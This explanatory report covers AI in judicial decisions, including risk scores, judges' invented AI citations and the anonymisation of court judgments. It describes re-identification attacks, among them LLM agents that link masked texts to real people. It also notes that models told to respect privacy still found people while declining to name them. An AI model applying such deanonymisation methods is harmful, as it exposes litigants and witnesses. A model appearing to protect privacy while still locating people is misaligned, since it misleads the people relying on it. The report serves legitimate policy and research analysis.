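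Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people have a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The Court of Justice held that a credit agency makes such a decision when it produces a score on which a lender "draws strongly". The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused consumers' loan applications in almost all cases if the score was too low. The judges reasoned that counting only the bank's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in people's protection, because the agency would not have to explain the score and the bank could not explain it without knowing how it worked.

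Loomis was in a similar position. Neither side's lawyers could say much about how COMPAS worked, and Northpointe would not disclose the formula. The Wisconsin court thought it was enough that Loomis could check the report's 21 questions and answers about his record and argue that the scores were wrong.

The SCHUFA ruling has limited legal application to courts. Its wording refers to credit agencies and to third parties deciding on contracts. Criminal courts handle personal data under a separate EU directive, which has its own restriction on automated decisions. Even under the GDPR, a statute can authorise an automated decision if it provides safeguards, such as the right to human intervention and the right to contest the result. A judge who hears both sides may already provide these. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the ruling also depends on a factual finding about how lenders behaved.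 Extending it to judges would require a similar finding about them.

The idea is still useful as a test because an auditor can count how often decisions follow the score without knowing what anyone was thinking. Dane County's supervision levels would do badly on this test because commissioners left them almost entirely to the formula.

However, a high rate of agreement doesn't prove that a judge has delegated the decision. If a judge's decisions and a points table are both based partly on convictions and missed hearings, they will often agree, even if the judge never looks at the score. Wisconsin's Department of Corrections expected its own staff to disagree with tools like COMPAS in about 10% of cases, so a court whose judges never disagreed with such a tool would need to explain why. The most informative cases are those in which the score conflicts with the rest of the file.

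### What invented citations can prove

Courts now have another kind of evidence, because language models sometimes cite cases that do not exist. In *FJL v TGO* (2026), heard in the High Court of South Africa, a divorced father wanted to move his two children from a private school to a cheaper public one. An acting (temporary) judge ruled against him and later ordered that the children stay at their current school while he tried to appeal.

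Shortly before the hearing on that order, the father's lawyers submitted a list of faulty citations in the judgment. Some real cases had the wrong reference, and some quotations contained passages from other judgments. The acting judge had also cited a case that did not exist, "Lubbe v Volkswagon SA", in five paragraphs. A senior law librarian and a court researcher confirmed the errors, and the father's lawyers accepted that the mother's counsel had not supplied them.

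The three appeal judges upheld the order on 31 July 2026, and two of them declined to discuss AI. Judge Ingrid Opperman, writing separately, called AI the most plausible explanation, certainly for the Lubbe case, but made no finding that the acting judge had used it. She wrote that she would have found a breach of section 34 of the constitution, the right to have a court decide a legal dispute, if she had been able to conclude that AI generated the reasoning and that "the true decision maker was a machine". This remark does not bind later courts because the outcome didn't depend on it.

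Opperman could not make a finding because the acting judge had not yet had a chance to answer, and she thought it improper to ask in private, so she referred the matter for a disciplinary investigation. *The right to a human judge*, by the law firm Webber Wentzel, sets out further obstacles that future litigants will face. Judges' deliberations are confidential in South Africa. Courts presume that judges keep their oath unless someone produces cogent evidence otherwise. The best evidence would be in the drafting process, which no rule requires a judge to reveal.

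Faulty citations are also weaker evidence that a judge delegated the decision than that nobody checked the sources. One judge might decide a case unaided and then ask a chatbot for authorities to support the result, while another might let the chatbot decide and then check every reference. Only the first judge's ruling could end up citing invented cases, even though that judge made the decision.

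A Quebec court made the finding that Opperman could not, though about an arbitrator. In *ARIHQ c. Santé Québec* (2026), Justice Martin Sheehan of the Superior Court of Quebec annulled an arbitration award in a dispute between care providers and a public health body. The award's analysis cited three court cases, an academic article and an arbitral award that did not exist, according to Gowling WLG's *Quebec court weighs in on AI use in arbitration*. *When AI Hallucinates the Law* (Lapierre, Rollat and Byk Giroux, 2026) reports Sheehan's conclusion that the arbitrator had "delegated part of his decision-making power". The underlying principle is that "he who decides must hear", according to the translated extracts in Barry Sookman's *AI ethics court overturns arbitration decision* (2026).

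Ziegler and Cyr (2026), in *Québec Superior Court annuls arbitral award due to fictitious authorities*, explain that the invented cases were central to the arbitrator's reasoning. Using AI was not itself the fault. One way to check whether invented sources were central is to remove them and see whether the rest still supports the result. BLG (2026), in *The Superior Court of Québec sets aside an arbitral award*, reads the judgment's guidance as covering judicial decisions too. In March 2026, a month before Sheehan's judgment, La Presse had reported on a Quebec judge's ruling that contained non-existent case law. Lee (2026), in *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision*, says that the judge had used AI to write it.

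India's Supreme Court has adopted the harshest rule. Opperman quotes its judgment of 2 July 2026, under which a ruling is "no decision in the eyes of the law" if any invented AI material enters the decision-making, whether or not it affected the result. But the rule does not test whether the judge delegated the decision. It would void a sound judgment over one invented citation, but not a judgment written by a machine with accurate citations. In Johannesburg, the lawyers for both parents agreed that the errors did not make the order void, and Opperman reached the same result as the acting judge by applying real authorities.

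### Judges who said what happened

Judges rarely admit that AI was used in preparing a ruling, and two American federal judges did so only after a senator asked. In July 2025, Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public schools. Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey ruled in a securities lawsuit. FedScoop reports that the two decisions contained errors, such as misquotations and references to parties from outside the case, and that the judges withdrew them after litigants complained.

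Wingate told Senator Charles Grassley, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity to help with drafting. The version on the docket was an early draft that had not gone through the normal review, according to ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members*. TribLive reports that Neals wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission, and that he called the release of the draft "human error".

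Whether this was delegation depends on what the judges had decided before their staff began to write. If Wingate had already decided to block the law and why, the order was a badly checked account of his own decision. If he had not, a clerk using a search tool in effect made the decision to suspend a state law. Wingate is equally responsible either way. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*, Grassley argued that a lawyer can't excuse a faulty brief by blaming a paralegal, and he held judges to the same standard.

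Wingate now requires a second independent review of every draft, with printed copies of all the cited cases attached, and Neals has banned clerks and interns from drafting opinions with AI, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges' Responses Owning Up to AI Use*. Printing the cases will catch invented ones, but it won't show whether the judge weighed the arguments.

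In Britain, tax judge Christopher McNall volunteered that he had used AI, mainly to summarise the papers, in *VP Evans & Ors v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2025). The First-tier Tribunal case concerned eleven appeals, with about £15 million at stake, in which the taxpayers wanted the tax authority, HMRC, to hand over documents. McNall stated that he had satisfied himself that the summaries were accurate. He wrote that he had not used AI for legal research and that the evaluation was entirely his own. He thought the case suitable because there was no hearing and he did not have to decide whether anyone was honest.

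McNall measured himself against a test from an earlier tax case, *Medpro Healthcare v HMRC*, which requires that a fair reading of the decision make clear that the judge exercised independent judgment. His decision does well on this test, and a reader can follow each step and disagree with it. He considers why HMRC might not have listed some of its own letters, and rejects as implausible the idea that it no longer had them. He gives no weight to a ruling from a parallel case that HMRC relied on. He then adopts neither side's position, ordering a narrower search than the taxpayers wanted and refusing them HMRC's internal documents.

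A fair reading is limited because it examines only the text, and language models can write text that sounds like careful weighing. McNall's statement therefore matters as much as his reasoning, because it gives an appeal court a specific claim to examine. The statement covers an easy case, however. Norton Rose Fulbright's *The use of AI in legal judgments* (2025) notes that summarising papers for a procedural application can't be compared with deciding substantive issues or evaluating oral evidence. The firm takes McNall's assurance about accuracy to mean that he had read the documents himself. If he had relied on the summaries alone, his judgment would also have missed whatever they omitted.

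### Is the software just another clerk?

Judges have long had help with drafting, and a judgment is not void just because a clerk wrote the first version. In *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude*, Milo (2026) recalls that in 1999, as a trainee lawyer in South Africa, he wrote the first draft of an arbitration award for the arbitrator, Peter Reynolds. Reynolds had first explained his views of the dispute and how to set out the award, and he later revised the draft substantially. The losing company learned of Milo's work from Reynolds's itemised bill and went to court, alleging that Reynolds had delegated the decision. The Supreme Court of Appeal sided with Reynolds. The parties had agreed that the assistant could do substantive work, and the ultimate question was whether the arbitrator "exercised his own judgment in deciding the issues".

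A judge who tells a program what the decision is and why, then rewrites its draft, seems no worse than Reynolds, who had formed his views before Milo began to write. A judge who requests a draft first, and forms a view by reading it, has a weaker claim to have decided the case, whether a person or a program wrote the draft.

But a language model also differs from a clerk. A judge can ask a clerk which documents she read and why she left out a witness, and the clerk can answer from memory. A language model can also generate an explanation, but it may not describe how the model produced the draft. A tired clerk may misread or overlook a precedent but seldom invents one with a plausible name and reference, as language models can. Webber Wentzel argues that such inventions make a judge's ordinary review ineffective because they look like law.

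Another difference is that the parties in Reynolds's case had agreed to his assistant's role, whereas litigants in court do not normally choose how the judge prepares a ruling. Arbitration can offer that choice for AI too. Milo describes an "AI Arbitrator" that the American Arbitration Association introduced in November 2025 for low-value construction disputes without witnesses. The parties check its summaries of their submissions, and a human arbitrator reviews and finalises its draft award.

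Software should be easier to supervise than a clerk in one respect, because a court can store every prompt, output and edit, while a conversation in a judge's office usually leaves no record. The log would show whether the judge had asked for arguments or for an answer, and how much of the draft the judge kept. This would solve much of Opperman's problem, provided that a disciplinary body or an appeal court could see the log.

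### One score, three uses

Suppose three judges each sentence a man for burglary. The men have identical records and the same COMPAS score for reoffending, 8 out of 10. Each judge must decide whether probation would be safe, and each chooses prison.

Judge Ames uses the score as background. She writes that the man broke into an occupied house and has twice violated probation, and adds that his score is consistent with this. In Judge Brook's court, the default is that anyone who scores 8 or more goes to prison unless the judge gives written reasons for departing from the rule. Brook writes that he sees no reason to depart. Judge Cole gives the score as the only ground, writing that the man scores 8 and is therefore unsuitable for probation.

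The tests come from different legal systems, but each can be applied as if it governed all three cases:

| Test | Ames: background | Brook: default | Cole: only ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Loomis*: do other stated factors independently support the sentence? | Yes | No | No |
| SCHUFA: do decisions draw strongly on the score? | Unknown without her other rulings | Very likely, if judges rarely depart | Yes |
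| *VP Evans*: does a fair reading show independent judgment? | Yes | No | No |
| Opperman: was a machine the true decision-maker? | Nothing suggests it | Unclear, as Brook may have weighed the file and agreed | Arguably, though Cole chose to treat the score as enough |
| Quebec: did the judge leave the core of the reasoning to someone or something else? | No | Largely | Yes |
| India: did invented material enter the decision? | No | No | No |

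Cole fails every test except India's, which he passes because the score is genuine. Brook's case is harder, and his court is partly at fault. Its rule makes prison the default based on a score, which *Loomis* forbids, and requires reasons only from judges who disagree, which CEPEJ's guidelines reject. But if Brook had mentioned the occupied house and the probation violations, his judgment would read much like Ames's, and an appeal court looking only at his reasons would not see that the default had influenced him.

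Ames passes every test that depends on what she wrote. But she may have seen the 8 first, made up her mind, and then searched the file for facts to support her decision, and her written judgment would be the same word for word. Only the SCHUFA approach might detect this, by comparing her rulings across many cases in which the score and the record disagree. It would be more reliable to withhold the score from her in randomly chosen cases and see whether her sentences change.

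## How are court records anonymised, and can people still be identified?

Comparing a judge's rulings and training a model to predict them both require a large collection of judgments. Judgments contain many private facts about the parties, and about witnesses and relatives who never chose to go to court. Many courts therefore mask identifying details in judgments before publishing them. Masking usually stops a stranger from finding a judgment by searching for someone's name. It works less well against people who already know something about the case, or who have the time or the software to look for clues.

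### Names and other clues

*The Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB)* (Pilán, Lison and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes direct from indirect identifiers. A direct identifier, such as a full name, phone number or case number, identifies one person by itself. An indirect identifier (or quasi-identifier) is a publicly known fact, such as an age, employer or home town, that can identify someone only in combination with others.

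Suppose a court deletes a vet's name from a judgment, but the text still says that she lives in a village of 800 people and broke her leg at a horse show on 3 May. Thousands of people are vets, 800 live in the village and a few dozen may have been hurt at horse shows that month, but probably only one person fits all three descriptions, and her neighbours would recognise her. Pilán and colleagues cite an estimate that gender, date of birth and postal code together can single out 63% to 87% of the US population.

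The owner of a database can calculate this kind of risk. A table is "k-anonymous" if nobody can narrow a record down to fewer than k people, so with k set at 5, every record fits at least five. Evert (2025), in *Assessing deanonymisation risk in unstructured text*, explains that no such calculation is possible for court judgments, because nobody can list every clue in a text or everything its readers might know. (Evert co-leads a German project that develops software to anonymise judgments.)

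Indirect identifiers are also far more common than direct ones. For the benchmark, twelve law students in Oslo went through 1,268 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights and marked 155,006 mentions of personal information. They classed 4.4% as direct identifiers of the person they had to protect and 63.4% as indirect ones, and left the rest readable. Almost half of the indirect identifiers were dates or times. A program that removed every direct identifier but nothing else would leave the great majority of the identifying details in place.

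Direct and indirect identifiers are not equally revealing, however. *Distilling Human-Aligned Privacy Sensitivity Assessment from Large Language Models* (March 2026) used a model to rate how sensitive the benchmark's test judgments were before and after masking. Masking 1,612 direct identifiers lowered the average rating by 0.34 points, whereas masking 19,197 indirect ones lowered it by 0.23. The rating measures how private a text seems, not whether anyone could work out who it is about.

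### From the court's file to the public version

At the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, software suggests what to mask and staff decide. Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus, who helped improve the system, describe it in *Anonymity at Risk* (2023). It first looks for text with a recognisable format, then uses a small language model to label the remaining words. Training that model on legal text raised the share of items needing a mask that it found (its recall) from 83% to 93%, and staff have to find the rest.

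They also need a rule about which details to anonymise. *Verantwortlichkeit und Vorgehen von sekundären Entscheiddatenbanken* (Kettiger, 2024) sets out a Swiss rule that covers the names of individuals, but not those of their lawyers, the lower courts, public authorities, or towns and villages. It calls for particular care with young people and victims of sexual offences. The ruling must stay intelligible, even if someone who already knows the details could recognise a party. Under this rule, the vet's village would normally stay in the text.

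Next, staff or software must link all mentions of the same person. "John Smith", "Mr Smith" and "the appellant's brother" may be one man, and a single missed mention can reveal his identity. They then replace each mention, ideally in the same way throughout, so that readers can still tell who did what. Evert illustrates the options with an invented accident, in which a Dr Emmett Brown drives through a fence at 25 Baslow Road. This report adds the example of a label below for comparison.

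| Method | Result | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | [blank] hit the fence at [blank] | Hard to follow, and loses the most information |
| Real initials | Dr E. B. hit the fence at 25 B. Road | Gives away the first letters |
| Random initials | Dr J. D. hit the fence at 11 E. Road | Random changes, such as new dates, can contradict each other |
| Role or label | The defendant hit the fence at Address 1 | Someone has to choose suitable labels |
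| Realistic substitute | Prof John Cage hit the fence at 9 High Street | Difficult to do for indirect identifiers |

The last step before publication is a check by another person. The Oslo students worked from a first pass by software but still had to add or correct about 24% of the marks. They then reviewed part of each other's work in pairs, and when in doubt they searched the web to see whether they could find the person. *Assessing Anonymity Techniques Employed in German Court Decisions* (Deuber, Keuchen and Christin, 2023) recommends something similar for courts, where one employee masks a judgment and a colleague briefly tries to undo it.

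The students spent an average of 22 minutes checking each judgment, although they covered only the introduction and the facts. Evert argues that full automation is the only way for Germany to publish as many as 1.5 million judgments a year. At 22 minutes each, checking that many would take 550,000 hours a year, or the work of roughly 340 full-time staff. This would be expensive for the courts but not impossible, so the choice between software and people depends partly on money.

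### What does 99% recall mean for one judgment?

The usual way to test masking software is to compare its output with the choices of human experts. Pilán and colleagues made this comparison stricter in their benchmark by counting an identifier as protected only if the software masks every mention of it. If a name appears four times and the software masks three, it gets no credit. The measure is

recall = identifiers masked at every mention ÷ identifiers the annotators marked

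with separate totals for direct and indirect identifiers. The totals include every annotator's choices, because there is more than one reasonable way to mask a text. (If the vet's village and job are gone, the date may be harmless.)

In one example, John Doe, a British researcher, brings a case against Sweden on 1 October 2021. Two annotators both mark his name and the case number as direct identifiers. As indirect identifiers, the first marks his nationality and the date, and the second marks Sweden, the date and his job. That makes four direct and five indirect marks. One program masks the name, the case number and the date, so its recall is 4 out of 4 for direct identifiers and 2 out of 5 for indirect ones. Presidio, a Microsoft tool, masks the name, Sweden and the date but misses the case number, so it scores 2 out of 4 and 3 out of 5. Presidio did better on indirect identifiers, but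 the case number it left visible could let readers look up the case and identify Doe.

Software could reach perfect recall by blacking out the whole page, so the benchmark also measures precision, the share of masked words that the annotators wanted masked. It weights each word by −log p, where p is the probability a language model assigns to the word from its context. Needlessly masking an informative word therefore lowers precision much more than needlessly masking a predictable one.

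Software that catches 99% of identifiers can still miss at least one in many judgments, because each judgment contains many identifiers. If a judgment has 20, and the software has an independent 99% chance of catching each one, the chance that it catches them all is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. It would therefore miss at least one identifier in about 18% of such judgments. To reduce that to 2%, the software would have to catch about 99.9% of identifiers.

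In practice the misses are not independent. Software that overlooks an unusual surname will probably overlook it in relatives' names too, which concentrates the errors in fewer judgments. With 20 identifiers in each judgment and 99% recall, the share of judgments that leak at least one identifier could be from 1%, if all the misses fall in the same judgments, to 20%, if no judgment has more than one. A court therefore can't work out from recall alone how many people it has exposed.

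Developers have started to report leaks per document as well. *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs* (2026) sets a target of 99% recall for structured identifiers such as passport numbers, and a separate target that at most 2% of documents contain a leak. Evert counts the share of texts with at least one miss and assumes that every miss reveals the person or company concerned. This is cautious, because a missed invoice number may mean nothing to anyone outside the firm that issued it.

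The software in Evert's project found 98.9% of the directly identifying information in tenancy judgments from German local courts and 99.1% in traffic judgments. If each judgment contained 20 identifiers and errors were independent, the software would miss at least one identifier in between 16% and 20% of judgments. Evert nevertheless considers automatic anonymisation feasible if developers adapt the software to each area of law and type of court.

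### What happens when people try to undo the masking?

Recall measures how well software agrees with the annotators, who may themselves have missed a clue to someone's identity. Researchers can test the anonymised records more directly by trying to re-identify the people in them.

The best-known attempt to identify parties in anonymised court records is a 2019 Swiss study by Kerstin Noëlle Vokinger and Urs Jakob Mühlematter. Swissinfo's *Study finds Big Data eliminates confidentiality in court judgements* reported that they collected 122,218 Supreme Court decisions and revealed identities in 84% of the judgments in less than an hour. The 84% refers only to a small group of those decisions. According to Kettiger (2022), in *Stand der Anonymisierung von Gerichtsurteilen in der Schweiz*, Vokinger and Mühlematter asked which drug companies had gone to the court over official price decisions between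 2000 and 2018, and which medicines were involved. They linked details in the rulings to the government's published data on medicines. The study shows that masking can fail when a public register contains the same facts as the judgment. It did not identify any private individuals, who seldom appear in such a register.

Deuber and colleagues tested a wider range of cases. They gave 54 German law students a selection of 50 published civil and criminal decisions. The students had up to 35 minutes for each decision and could use only the public internet. The decisions contained 484 masked items, and for 184 of these (38%), at least one student gave an answer with some confidence. The researchers could check 294 of the students' answers, and 262 of those were correct.

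The students' success depended heavily on the choice of mask. Real initials and roles such as "the claimant" each made up 23% of the items they could attack, but initials accounted for 45% of the confirmed successes and roles for only 12%. Courts therefore have reason to stop using real initials, although some German judges still dismiss complaints because they consider initials anonymous enough. Better masks would not have solved the whole problem, since about half of the justifications for confirmed answers relied on some other fact, in the decision or elsewhere, that fitted only one person or organisation.

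These successes were often less serious than they sound, because the masked items included cities, web addresses and public authorities. Only about a quarter of the confirmed answers were names of people, and some of those people may have been lawyers or expert witnesses. Evert's project later ran a smaller test that was closer to a private litigant's concerns. Six people tried to undo the anonymisation of ten local-court judgments that the project had chosen for their many risky clues. They identified an insurance company and a city, but no individual. They also made several confident mistakes, such as matching a judgment to press reports of a similar accident whose date was exactly a month off.

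Evert's project carefully masked 17 judgments in more prominent cases, but a few re-identification attacks still succeeded, mostly because newspapers had covered the case. Anyone searching online could use such coverage to identify the people involved. In an ordinary tenancy dispute, the main risk is probably an acquaintance who already knows part of the story.

### Can language models do it?

Nyffenegger and colleagues ran the first large test of language models on masked rulings. They gave several models 7,673 decisions of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court from 2019 and asked for the missing names. Two small models trained on legal text each identified the same one person, and the other models identified nobody.

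That was weak evidence of safety even then. Nobody knew how many of the rulings contained enough clues to identify someone. GPT-4, the strongest model in the study, was tested on only 50 of them, and it repeatedly answered that the person was not in the text. Nyffenegger and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have trained it to refuse such requests.

They then tested the models on seven rulings in which they had already identified the person by comparing the rulings with newspaper articles. No model could name any of the seven unaided. When a retrieval system supplied passages from relevant articles that people had collected, GPT-4 identified five, although it gave the full name only once. In the version published in June 2024, Nyffenegger and colleagues concluded that the risk was minimal "for now" in the vast majority of cases. In August 2025, *A Survey on Current Trends and Recent Advances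 in Text Anonymization* still cited this finding as the state of knowledge on Swiss rulings.

In later tests, the software had more information to work with. *Re-identification of De-identified Documents with Autoregressive Infilling* (Charpentier and Lison, 2025) describes a system that searches a collection of background documents and then fills in each masked item. It recovered up to 80% of the masked items across biographies, court rulings and synthetic medical notes. It did better with more background material, which at the highest level included the original documents.

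In October 2025 the same researchers published a stronger version, tested on 127 masked judgments from the human rights court in Strasbourg. Charpentier and Lison (2025), in *Stronger Re-identification Attacks through Reasoning and Aggregation*, used a small version of Alibaba's Qwen3 model and reported these best results:

| Background documents | Direct identifiers recovered | Indirect identifiers recovered | All |
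|---|---|---|---|
| Legal summaries, reports and invented articles about the cases | 6.6% | 16.2% | 15.3% |
| The same, plus the original judgments | 81.5% | 55.2% | 57.2% |

With general background knowledge, the system could restore some dates and places but rarely a name or case number. The test in the second row is realistic for Strasbourg, even though it resembles copying, because the originals are on the court's website. Masking a copy for a training set does little to protect people if the unmasked text remains online.

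By 2026, AI agents could search the web themselves, so nobody had to collect the newspaper articles in advance. Li used widely available agents to link 6 of 24 anonymised interviews with scientists to specific publications (*Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, 2026). Ko, Jeong and colleagues repeated a classic test on anonymous Netflix film ratings (*From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, 2026). When given the least information per person, agents identified 79.2% of people, compared with 56.0% for an older matching method.

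The most recent of these tests, from October 2026, is also the most worrying for courts. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) used fifteen model configurations to try to identify people from anonymised interview transcripts. After they masked names and similar details in a sample of the transcripts, at least one configuration still identified the person in 85.3% of them. A single configuration would probably identify fewer people.

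Wen and Li also found that instructing a model to respect privacy stopped it from naming people but not from finding them. Some configurations named nobody, yet the right person appeared in their search results for up to 62% of the transcripts. This makes it less reassuring that GPT-4 did not name people in the Swiss study. A court that tests its masking with a chatbot that avoids naming people may only be measuring the chatbot's tendency to withhold names.

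None of the 2026 tests used court judgments. Scientists publish papers and have web pages, whereas Evert notes that most litigants are ordinary people with little about them online. The results therefore don't show that agents could name 85% of the people in masked rulings. But they do show that the 2024 "for now" no longer holds for anyone whose case was in the press, because agents can now collect and compare reports.

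### Is a masked record still personal data?

Whether people can still be identified determines which legal duties apply. Under the GDPR, anonymised data are no longer personal data, so anyone may share them without the consent of the people concerned or another legal basis. In pseudonymised data, a code or label replaces the name, but someone can still link the data to the person, so they generally remain personal data. *Open Data, Privacy, and Fair Information Principles* (2025) cites the internet search records that AOL released in 2006 as an example of how little protection replacing names may give. AOL had replaced its users' names with numbers, but their searches revealed enough to identify people.

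A court decision can be legally anonymous even if re-identification is possible. German law treats a decision as anonymous if uncovering the facts about someone would take an unreasonable amount of time, money and labour, and the GDPR has a similar test. Deuber and colleagues calculated that an average attack in their experiment took 33 minutes and cost €7. They argue that this must count as reasonable effort, because otherwise almost everything would be anonymous. If so, many published German decisions are not legally anonymous. Under this test, an unchanged judgment can also lose its anonymity if searching becomes easier.

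In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that pseudonymised data are not automatically personal data for everyone who receives them. It depends on whether the recipient has means of identifying the person that it is reasonably likely to use. The case concerned the Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that deals with failing banks, which had collected comments from the shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank. It passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte with codes instead of names, and only the board could match the codes to people. Because the board could identify the people who had commented, it still had to tell them, when it collected the comments, who might receive them.

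By the same reasoning, a court that replaces the names in a case file before sending it to an AI company is still handling personal data, because it keeps the original. The company might not be handling personal data if it has no realistic way to identify anyone, but this would be harder to argue if its product can search the web and compare what it finds.

CEPEJ's guidelines are inconsistent about whether courts must pseudonymise data. The summary says that privacy requirements "mandate" it, but the detailed section only lists it among safeguards that courts "may" adopt, describing it as replacing personal data locally before loading a file into the system. Pseudonymisation suits this purpose better than anonymisation because a judge who asks for a draft order needs the real names restored. *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs* therefore requires software to restore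 at least 99% of the placeholders correctly. A restoration error could put the wrong party's name in an order.

### Why some courts publish names

German judges have derived a duty to publish judgments from democracy and the rule of law, even though secrecy would better protect privacy. People need to know how courts interpret the law in order to follow it, and they can't scrutinise rulings they never see. Yet Deuber and colleagues report that official portals published only 2.3% of German decisions over a decade. Nyffenegger and colleagues think courts may be withholding judgments partly because they fear liability if anonymisation fails.

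Courts differ on whether to publish people's names. The Wisconsin Supreme Court published Eric Loomis's name, charges and risk scores. The Netherlands puts many judgments online but replaces the names of individuals with terms such as "plaintiff" and "defendant". The European Court of Human Rights makes documents public by default, and applicants who want anonymity have to ask for it.

Names in court records help outsiders check whether a court treats a minister or a large company like everyone else, but they also link people to a case long after it ends. Nyffenegger and colleagues mention at least 18 name-change requests in Switzerland over a decade from convicted people who had been re-identified.

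The case for masking companies is weaker. Deuber and colleagues recommend it, partly because a company's name can help identify a person. They also warn that analysts could otherwise count how often an insurer has to be sued before it pays, but many policyholders would want that information. A court could instead name companies by default and mask them when the name would expose an individual, such as the owner of a small family firm.

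Masking can also remove the facts that explain a judgment. A malpractice ruling may depend on whether the doctor was a specialist. If the court deletes the specialty, the reason the patient won is missing for both readers and models trained on the text. The Swiss rule accepts some risk of recognition to avoid this. That seems sensible for most cases, although it does little to protect people who are easily identified by such details, such as a village vet.

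A court cannot easily withdraw a name once it has published it. The European Court of Human Rights lets applicants request anonymity after publication, so Pilán and colleagues left recent judgments out of their benchmark. But anyone can download the benchmark, including the real names in the older judgments, and a successful request to the court would not delete those copies.

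## What does anonymised data leave unsolved?

Even if masking always hid people's identities, a model trained on masked judgments could still treat groups differently, and it would learn only from rulings that courts chose to publish. Masking old judgments also doesn't protect the identities of people in a new case that a judge types into a tool.

### Clues to sex, wealth and origin

A Chinese court might remove a defendant's name and *hukou* (the official registration that classes people as rural or urban) from a theft judgment, but leave in that he slept in a dormitory on a building site and sent his wages to his parents' village. These details are proxies for his *hukou* because they suggest that he is a rural migrant. If courts gave rural migrants longer sentences in the past, a model trained on their judgments can learn to predict longer sentences for defendants who lived in such dormitories.

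A person's sex is often easy to infer. *HALF* (2025), a test of fairness in language models, used 1,000 case summaries from the European Court of Human Rights. Where the applicant's sex was not recorded, OpenAI's o4-mini model tried to infer it from the text, which cut the unknown share from 38.6% to 15.1%. A manual check of 50 cases found no obvious systematic errors. The texts still contained the applicants' real names, which probably helped, but pronouns and words such as "wife" would remain after a court removed the names.

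*FairLex* (Chalkidis, Pasini and colleagues, 2022) measured how well small language models predict rulings for different groups. One model predicted whether the Swiss Federal Supreme Court would at least partly grant a request. Another predicted which of six bands a Chinese prison sentence fell into. The scores below are macro-F1, out of a maximum of 100. Macro-F1 combines precision and recall into a score for each possible outcome, then averages those scores so that a rare outcome counts as much as a common one.

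| Rulings | Groups compared | Highest score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss | Language | French, 70.6 | Italian, 65.2 |
| Swiss | Area of law | Criminal, 83.4 | Public, 56.9 |
| Swiss | Region of origin | Eastern Switzerland, 73.6 | Federal courts, 63.9 |
| Chinese | Defendant's sex | Male, 60.3 | Female, 60.1 |
| Chinese | Region of court | Beijing, 66.8 | Sichuan, 56.4 |

The near-equal scores for men and women show only that the model was about equally accurate for both. If courts had sentenced one sex more harshly for the same conduct, a model that accurately reproduced their decisions would also score equally well for both.

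Chalkidis and colleagues also tried adversarial removal, a method meant to keep information about the group out of the model's internal representation of the text. A second program predicts the group from that representation, and training penalises the model when the prediction is correct. The differences between groups shrank in only one of the table's five comparisons, between Chinese regions, and grew in the other four, even though this method should work better than deleting words because it also targets proxies.

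Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on Trial*, tested more directly whether a trait changes the sentence. They took 1,100 Chinese judgments, changed one detail at a time, such as the defendant's sex or wealth, and had 16 language models sentence each version. On average, the change altered the sentence in more than 15% of judgments. Wealth had a significant effect in 10 of 13 models. Where sex had an effect, women generally got lighter sentences. Rural defendants tended to get heavier ones where household registration had an effect. Earlier research found both patterns among human decision-makers. The more accurate models were also more biased, perhaps because they had learned these patterns along with the law.

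None of these models was fit to advise a judge, because their sentences differed from the real ones by more than five years on average. Most were small or mid-sized, so the results may not hold for the much stronger models of late 2026. The experiment also measured the effect of traits included in the models' input. Deleting a trait would remove its direct effect but leave any proxies in place.

Anonymisation can make bias harder to detect, because an auditor has to know who belongs to which group. *Equality before the Law* (2021) had to match a set of Chinese criminal cases to the originals on the court system's website to recover each defendant's sex and the court's region. It found much larger inconsistencies between regions than between men and women. A court that deletes such details from its training data could keep them in a separate, restricted file for audits.

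### Facts the case turns on

Dates can matter as much to a ruling as a doctor's specialty does in a malpractice case. A US veteran who claims disability compensation may have to show that an injury dates from military service. *Pile of Law* (2022) reports that when researchers ran a health-privacy filter on disability decisions by the Board of Veterans' Appeals and the Department of Labor, it flagged virtually all of them. Dates appeared in 99%, and almost all named a medical facility. US health-privacy law does not bind these two bodies, but a court that applied the law's standards mechanically would damage nearly every decision of this kind.

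Removing ages and sums of money can also remove facts that affect the sentence. In a Chinese theft case, the amount stolen helps determine the sentencing range, and a defendant under 18 must receive a lighter sentence. A court can sometimes hide the exact age or amount but keep what matters legally, for example by writing "aged 16 or 17". Moving all the dates in a judgment by the same number of days preserves the intervals that deadlines depend on, but it may put an event on the wrong side of a change in the law.

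Masking's effect on accuracy is hard to measure because researchers usually start from published judgments and have no unmasked version for comparison. As a rough guide, hiding the group in the adversarial removal experiment lowered macro-F1 by 2.3 to 6.9 points across the five comparisons. That method changes how a model learns and deletes no words, so masking dates or sums could have a larger or smaller effect.

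France is considering separate versions of court decisions for different readers. The Ministère de la Justice's *Rapport sur l’évolution de l’open data des décisions de justice* (2025) contains the proposals of a working group chaired by Daniel Ludet, an honorary judge of the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil and criminal court. The free public version would omit place names, company names, dates such as dates of birth, and the names of all individuals. Legal publishers, software companies and researchers could get fuller texts through a paid service, under agreements with the Cour de cassation. This would preserve useful training data, but the public could no longer read the texts used to train a commercial model.

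### The rulings that are missing

A model can learn only from the judgments it is given, and these are seldom a fair sample. Since 2014, China's Supreme People's Court has required courts to upload their decisions to China Judgments Online, one of the world's largest collections. The site held more than 166 million decisions by July 2026, according to Wu and Yang's *Missing Cases in China's Courts*. But annual uploads fell from 19.2 million in 2020 to 5.1 million in 2023, according to court figures reported by the South China Morning Post.

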